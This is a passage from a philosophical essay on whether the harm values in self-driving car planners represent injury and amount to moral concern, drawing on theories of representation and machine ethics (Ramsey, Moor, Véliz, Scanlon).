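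No published study appears to show that a harm value has reduced injuries outside simulation. The Munich planner, EthicAR, the British steering system and the manoeuvres by Arab and colleagues have results only from simulated driving, and Soni and Fox's test vehicle had no measure of injury. Crash records from automated cars can't settle the question yet because severe injuries are rare in them. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) screens artificial records meant to make up for that shortage. In its model, whether a vulnerable road user was involved mainly helps distinguish minor injuries from none, while moderate and worse injuries depend more on the speed limit and the type of road.

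A direct comparison would need a very large fleet. To show reliably that a harm value cuts serious injuries by 20 per cent, researchers would need about 350 serious injuries among cars without one and about 280 among cars with one over the same distance. A track test would be much cheaper. Two otherwise identical cars could drive past the parked van, one with an injury curve and one with the same harm value at every speed, while engineers recorded each car's speed before the dummy appeared. This would show whether the harm value changes how the car drives, but engineers would still have to use the curve to predict how many injuries it would prevent.

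## Whether a harm value amounts to concern for the person

A track test could show that a harm value changes how a car drives past a parked van, but someone could still doubt that the value represents injury, because engineers could have called the number anything. Even if it does represent injury, the car may slow down because of it without any concern for the pedestrian, just as a thermostat turns on the heat without concern for someone who is cold.

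### Whether the number stands for anything

Philosophers have a similar argument about brains. Neuroscientists often say that a cell represents something, such as an edge, because it fires whenever the animal sees one. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) thinks they say this too easily. His "job description challenge" requires anyone who calls an internal state a representation to explain how it works as one inside the system. For Ramsey, it isn't enough that the state responds reliably to one thing and then causes another. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, but nobody says that it represents them. Sprevak's review of the book says that, on Ramsey's view, scientists could call most of these states relays or dispositions instead, and their work would go on much as before.

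Ramsey illustrates the difference with two driverless cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend. One has a rod sticking out of its side, and when the wall pushes the rod in, the steering wheel turns away from the wall. The other has a rudder that slides along an S-shaped groove inside the car, and the front wheels point wherever the rudder points. The rod only passes on a push, but the groove serves as a map, because its match with the road gets the car round the bend.

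A bumper switch that applies the brakes on contact is like the rod, while the Munich harm equation is more like the groove. The equation estimates what a collision would do to a pedestrian whom the car hasn't hit and almost certainly never will. No injury has happened yet, so the equation can't be a relay for one. The planner can avoid the worst collisions only to the extent that the equation's curve matches how injuries actually rise with speed. Ramsey accepts models of this kind as representations.

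A harm value also pushes the planner away from some paths. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks when a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation. In Ward's view, a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract doesn't represent the command "contract", because it only triggers the contraction. To count as a representation, a state has to help bring about an outcome without being tied to one particular behaviour.

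By this standard, a rule that applies full braking before any imminent collision is a trigger. A harm value seems to meet the standard, because it can make a car wait behind a cyclist, move over for a pedestrian or slow down beside a van, all of which help limit injuries. The flat collision penalty in QuAD, the Waabi planner, would also meet it, since it can lead to braking or steering. But that penalty helps the car avoid collisions of any kind, so it would represent collisions rather than injuries.

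### What the number is for

Suppose two engineers write the same S-shaped curve into two cars. One fitted it to the medical records of pedestrians after crashes, and the other chose it because it alarmed passengers least on test rides. The code is identical, but it's hard to believe that both curves are about injury.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea both think that the content of a state depends on what the state is for, which can explain the difference between the two planners. Millikan asks what has to be true for whatever uses the state to do its job in the normal way. Shea requires a function, which can come from evolution, learning or deliberate design, and a relation to the world, such as a correlation, that the system exploits to carry out that function. The planner with the fitted curve is meant to keep injuries down, and it does this by exploiting the correlation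 between the curve and real injuries. The other planner is meant to keep passengers calm, so although its curve may match injuries just as well, it does so only by coincidence.

Fred Dretske adds that a representation must be capable of error. His view, which the book review *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* calls functional indication, is roughly that a state represents something if the system uses the state because it indicates that thing. If the state occurs when the thing is absent, the system has made an error. Ramsey calls Dretske's work perhaps the clearest defence of treating states that simply respond to stimuli as representations, but he isn't convinced.

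Suppose the company starts selling taller cars, and pedestrians' injuries become twice as frequent as the fitted curve predicts. That curve is now wrong, even if no one checks it. The curve from the test rides contains the same figures, but it isn't wrong as long as the passengers stay calm. A harm value can therefore be about injury even if it is never updated with new injury data, provided that engineers originally based it on injuries and the planner uses it to avoid them. The penalties in Google's patent were not based on injuries.

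The car can't detect that its curve is out of date. Engineers gave the curve its function and only they can repair it, so its content depends on them, as a fuel gauge's does on its makers. The harm value is still more than a number that designers read in a certain way. A fuel gauge measures fuel because of its designers' purposes and its connection to the tank, and a driver can't change that by deciding to read it as a measure of tyre pressure.

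Some philosophers would still distinguish harm values from brain states. *Representation Re-construed* proposes that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they regard as organisms. Someone who doesn't regard a car as an organism could then accept that its harm value represents injury the way a gauge represents fuel, but not the way an animal's brain represents food.

A harm value, even an accurate one, describes people in a type of collision in general. To apply it to one pedestrian, the software has to keep track of that pedestrian. Uber's software in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco both failed to do this, so even a perfect injury curve would not have helped either one represent what was about to happen to the woman in front of its car.

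### A learned planner with no harm variable

A programmer could not point to a line of code in a planner such as EthicAR and call it "harm". David Kirsh's work on explicit information suggests that this matters less than it seems, because he considers information explicit to the extent that the process that needs it can use it immediately. "5" and "the cube root of 125" name the same number, but the second takes more work to use.

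Someone could calculate an approximate harm value from EthicAR's inputs, so the inputs contain that information implicitly, as the expression "the cube root of 125" contains 5. If a probe could read the value from inside the network as a weighted sum, the information would be close to explicit, because the network's next layer also starts by taking weighted sums. In hand-written software, by contrast, a harm variable may be explicit for the engineers who read it but not for a planner that never uses it.

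What such a hidden quantity would represent depends on the training. EthicAR's training penalised expected harm. If the network developed a quantity that rises with harm, and training kept it because it lowered that penalty, then Shea's conditions seem to be met, and the quantity's function would come from training.

A planner that copies human drivers may also develop a quantity that is high beside playgrounds, but training would have kept it because it helped predict where drivers slow down. If drivers started to speed past playgrounds and the company retrained the planner on new recordings, the quantity would fall, even though children there would be in more danger. The quantity would therefore represent drivers' habits, which only sometimes follow the risk of injury.

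The planner may also contain no quantity that rises and falls with injury, because a network can produce cautious paths through thousands of small adjustments, none of which tracks injury. Even if this kept pedestrians safe, none of these philosophers would have grounds to say that the planner represents their injuries.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

If a harm value is about injury, it still doesn't follow that the car takes the pedestrian into account in any moral sense. A life insurer's tables are about death, and nobody credits the tables with concern for the customers. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four ways in which a machine can be an ethical agent:

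- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount.
- An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict.
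- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adults do.

Moor describes explicit agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A car that follows Mobileye's distance rule is an implicit agent. The Munich planner is closer to being explicit, because it contains three ethical principles and a way to settle the frequent conflicts between them. But it applies these principles only to the risks of driving, with weights that someone else chose. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and the Munich planner seems to be such a case.

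Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) set a higher standard in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. They argue that a machine that is given a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and picks the one with the best total is still only an implicit agent, even if it works out the numbers itself, as long as it does so without autonomy. This is a fair description of the Munich planner.

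They also object that Moor's distinction depends on a machine's internal logic, which outsiders often can't examine, and they propose a test based on behaviour. Under this test, a machine is an explicit agent in a given situation if two conditions hold. First, observers have a theory of which actions are ethical that partly predicts what the machine does, and predicts it better than any other known theory. Second, nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose an action that the theory counts as ethical.

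Their example is a robot floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and stairs. If the manufacturer can prove that the robot will never push the toddler down the stairs, the robot is an implicit agent. If the robot usually avoids this by predicting the consequences of its actions, but the manufacturer can't guarantee that it always will, it may be an explicit agent. They think that an implicit agent's failure is evidence of a defective product, but that product liability rules no longer suit an explicit agent.

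Parents would presumably prefer the robot that comes with a proof of safety, and a pedestrian likewise gains nothing from a car's being an explicit agent if engineers can guarantee safe behaviour without it. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues reply that such guarantees are often impossible in an open environment. They give the example of a car that could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule, where a car that can only follow fixed rules may fail. This is a good argument for flexible software, and for explicit agency as a means to safety, but it doesn't show that the car has any concern for the people it protects.

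### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think that even perfect decisions by a machine would lack something morally important. Their argument is about autonomous weapons, but it also bears on cars. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, discusses it in detail. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides a matter of life and death must act for the right reasons.
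2. To act for a reason, an agent has to do more than behave as the reason requires. It has to treat the reason as counting in favour of the action, which takes an attitude such as a belief.
3. Machines don't have such attitudes.
4. Therefore a machine that decides a matter of life and death fails to meet the requirement, however good its decisions are.

They support the first premise with the case of a sociopathic soldier. He fights in a just war, obeys orders and attacks only legitimate targets, but he never treats the suffering he causes as a reason against doing anything. They argue that anyone uneasy about sending him to war should also be uneasy about sending a machine. They don't think this objection rules out such machines, because large enough benefits could outweigh it.

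The second premise relies on a distinction between the reason why someone did something and a reason for which they did it. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis gives the example of a man who misses a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping can be the reason why he missed it, but it isn't a reason for which he missed it, since he didn't consider it and decide to stay away. Similarly, a harm value of 0.3 can be the reason why a car braked, but if the third premise is true, it is never a reason for which the car braked.

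Purves, Jenkins and Strawser don't want to condemn driverless cars along with weapons, and they point out that cars have a peaceful purpose and make lethal decisions only rarely. Dombrovszki is unconvinced, partly because they don't say how many lethal decisions would be acceptable. The point about rarity is also weaker for a planner that calculates harm. The Munich planner divides small risks of serious injury among the people around it in every planning cycle. If shifting a slight risk of death from one person to another is a life-and-death decision, a car with such a planner makes these decisions continually. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that perhaps no autonomous system could meet their standard.

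Dombrovszki's main reply is that the right reasons can belong to other people. In an army, commanders are responsible for their orders, so it may be enough that they give them with the right intention. For a car, the engineers and managers who chose the harm curve and the limit on risk fill that role. They can have beliefs about pedestrians and want to protect them. This reply works best when they made a definite choice about injury, and less well for a learned planner whose caution nobody specifically intended.

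*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022), a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, compares machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. Real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons, but some won't, and a machine that can't act for the wrong reasons may be preferable. The comparison is even more favourable to cars, because human drivers tailgate out of anger and speed to impress their friends, while a car that can't act for good reasons can't act from those motives either.

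### Whether concern requires feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, traces the problem to a lack of sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Her moral zombies would act exactly as people do but feel nothing, and she thinks that algorithms resemble them in some of their tasks. Her argument has these steps:

1. Moral agents govern themselves, respond to reasons and answer to others for what they do.
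2. All of this requires moral understanding, which includes knowing what it means to hurt someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pleasure and pain can know this.
4. There is no good evidence that algorithms feel anything.
5. So there is no good reason to regard algorithms as moral agents.

Véliz states the conclusion more firmly, but she admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks. She also doesn't claim that people must have felt a particular kind of pain to sympathise with it, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

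Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. She argues that the person's aching arms aren't a reason for the robot, because it has no idea how aching arms feel and no desire to relieve them; it is following an instruction. In her view, a machine's values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with a number for how much each one weighs. The Munich planner's score is close to being literally such a list, with risk to others alongside comfort and progress. Véliz also rejects Moor's category of explicit agents without consciousness, because she thinks only a full agent could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

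The argument depends mostly on its third step. Véliz supports this step by saying that people making decisions flinch at the thought of hurting someone because they remember being hurt. This shows how feeling guides human beings, but not that only feeling could guide decisions in this way. She also mentions psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and still fail to appreciate morality, which is good evidence that intelligence isn't enough. But psychopaths can feel pain themselves. They lack emotion about other people's pain, so their case provides little evidence about what a being without any sensations could understand.

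Moor replies in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that a chess program isn't conscious but plays good chess because it has the right information and processes it well. He asks why ethics should be different. A robot without empathy might overlook what people need, so Moor suggests giving it a theory of human needs that includes the outward signs of emotion to watch for. An injury curve is a small part of such a theory, and software can use it to predict a broken leg without ever having felt one.

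Véliz answers that a machine can only pursue stand-ins for what matters morally. A program that avoids making people cry would usually avoid hurting them, but it would also refuse to vaccinate children. The harm value has the same weakness. A car could terrify an old man at a crossing by passing quickly and very close, and the harm value would not count his terror. Engineers could add a penalty for frightening people, and then discover something else they had left out.

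Her other answer is that calling algorithms moral agents gains nothing and could let the people who build them escape blame. She thinks punishing a robot would be mere theatre. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues instead that military robots will sometimes make mistakes and should be able to respond appropriately when people blame them. No car described so far responds to blame in that way, and after the Cruise crash regulators acted against the company. The danger that builders escape blame is a good reason to hold them responsible, whether or not the car is a moral agent. But it doesn't show that the car isn't one, since a belief can have bad consequences and still be true.

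Moor has the better case on predicting injuries, because crash records can show whether the software does it well. Véliz is more persuasive on whether the car values the person, because nothing in a harm equation seems to make an injury matter to the car. An agent can be explicit in Moor's sense without injuries mattering to it.

### What drivers owe pedestrians

The disagreement about machine minds matters less if pedestrians have no claim on a driver's state of mind. Suppose a driver stops for a child only because a police car is parked nearby. People may think less of her when they learn why she stopped, but she hasn't wronged the child, because all she owed the child was to drive safely. Another driver who cares deeply about the child but brakes too late has failed to do that, and her concern is no defence.

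The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an agent's reasons usually affect how much blame or credit the agent deserves, and only rarely whether the action was permissible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act applies a similar standard to self-driving cars. It compares them with careful and competent drivers, and a driver can be both without any particular feeling towards pedestrians.

This view conflicts with the first premise of the argument about right reasons. The sociopathic soldier makes that premise attractive, but his job is to kill people on purpose, and those people may seem entitled to have someone take their deaths seriously. A self-driving car is meant to get past people without touching them, so it's much less obvious that a pedestrian who crosses the road unharmed has been denied anything they were entitled to.

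Motives still matter because they help predict what someone will do next. The driver who stopped because of the police car may not stop when it is absent. People want drivers to care about pedestrians partly because caring drivers are careful even when nobody is watching and in situations that no rule covers. If a car's software can be as reliable without caring, this reason for wanting it to care no longer applies.

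### Two cars that drive identically

Suppose one car calculates harm with a curve like the Munich planner's, and another uses only a large table of speeds, gaps and braking rates. Engineers have tuned the table so that both cars do exactly the same thing in every situation either will ever meet. The table-driven car hits a woman who steps out from behind a van, and she breaks her leg. The calculating car would have hit her at the same speed. Does she have any complaint against the table-driven car that she wouldn't also have against the calculating car?

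She can't say that the table put her in more danger. She might say that the car didn't take her into account, but Véliz and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would say the same of the calculating car. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' test depends only on what observers can predict and guarantee, so it would distinguish the two cars only if engineers could guarantee the behaviour of one and not the other. The theories of representation do distinguish them, since only the calculating car contains a number that stands for injuries like hers. But it's hard to see why she was entitled to such a number, since nobody objects to a crash barrier for lacking one.

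She may have a complaint against the company, depending on how its engineers arrived at the table. If they used injury curves, they considered people like her in advance instead of leaving the calculation to the car. If they only wanted to keep compensation payments down, she could fairly resent it. On Scanlon's view, though, that motive would mostly be a reason to think badly of the company, and it didn't make the car drive any worse.

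Her best complaint is that the table is harder to correct when something changes. The two cars behave the same way only in the situations they will actually meet. Suppose the company had fitted a taller bonnet, which makes injuries worse at the same speed. In the calculating car, engineers could update the injury curve, and the car would slow down wherever the extra harm outweighed the delay. The table has no entry for bonnet height, and nothing in it shows which speeds depended on the old height. Pedestrians would be relying on someone at the company to remember why those speeds were chosen. The company could address this by keeping good records and retesting the car after every change, but she would be entitled to ask whether it did.

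She could also ask what injury the company expected and why it thought the risk acceptable. The calculating car could have stored the figures it used. For the table-driven car, she would need the company's development files, which may no longer exist.

The same openness could give her more to object to in the calculating car. Suppose its software halves the weight of her risk because she crossed illegally. Her lawyer could find the factor of 0.5 in the code and ask the company to defend it. The other car behaves identically, so its table must be just as unfair to her. But the unfairness would be spread over thousands of speeds and distances, and she might never discover it.
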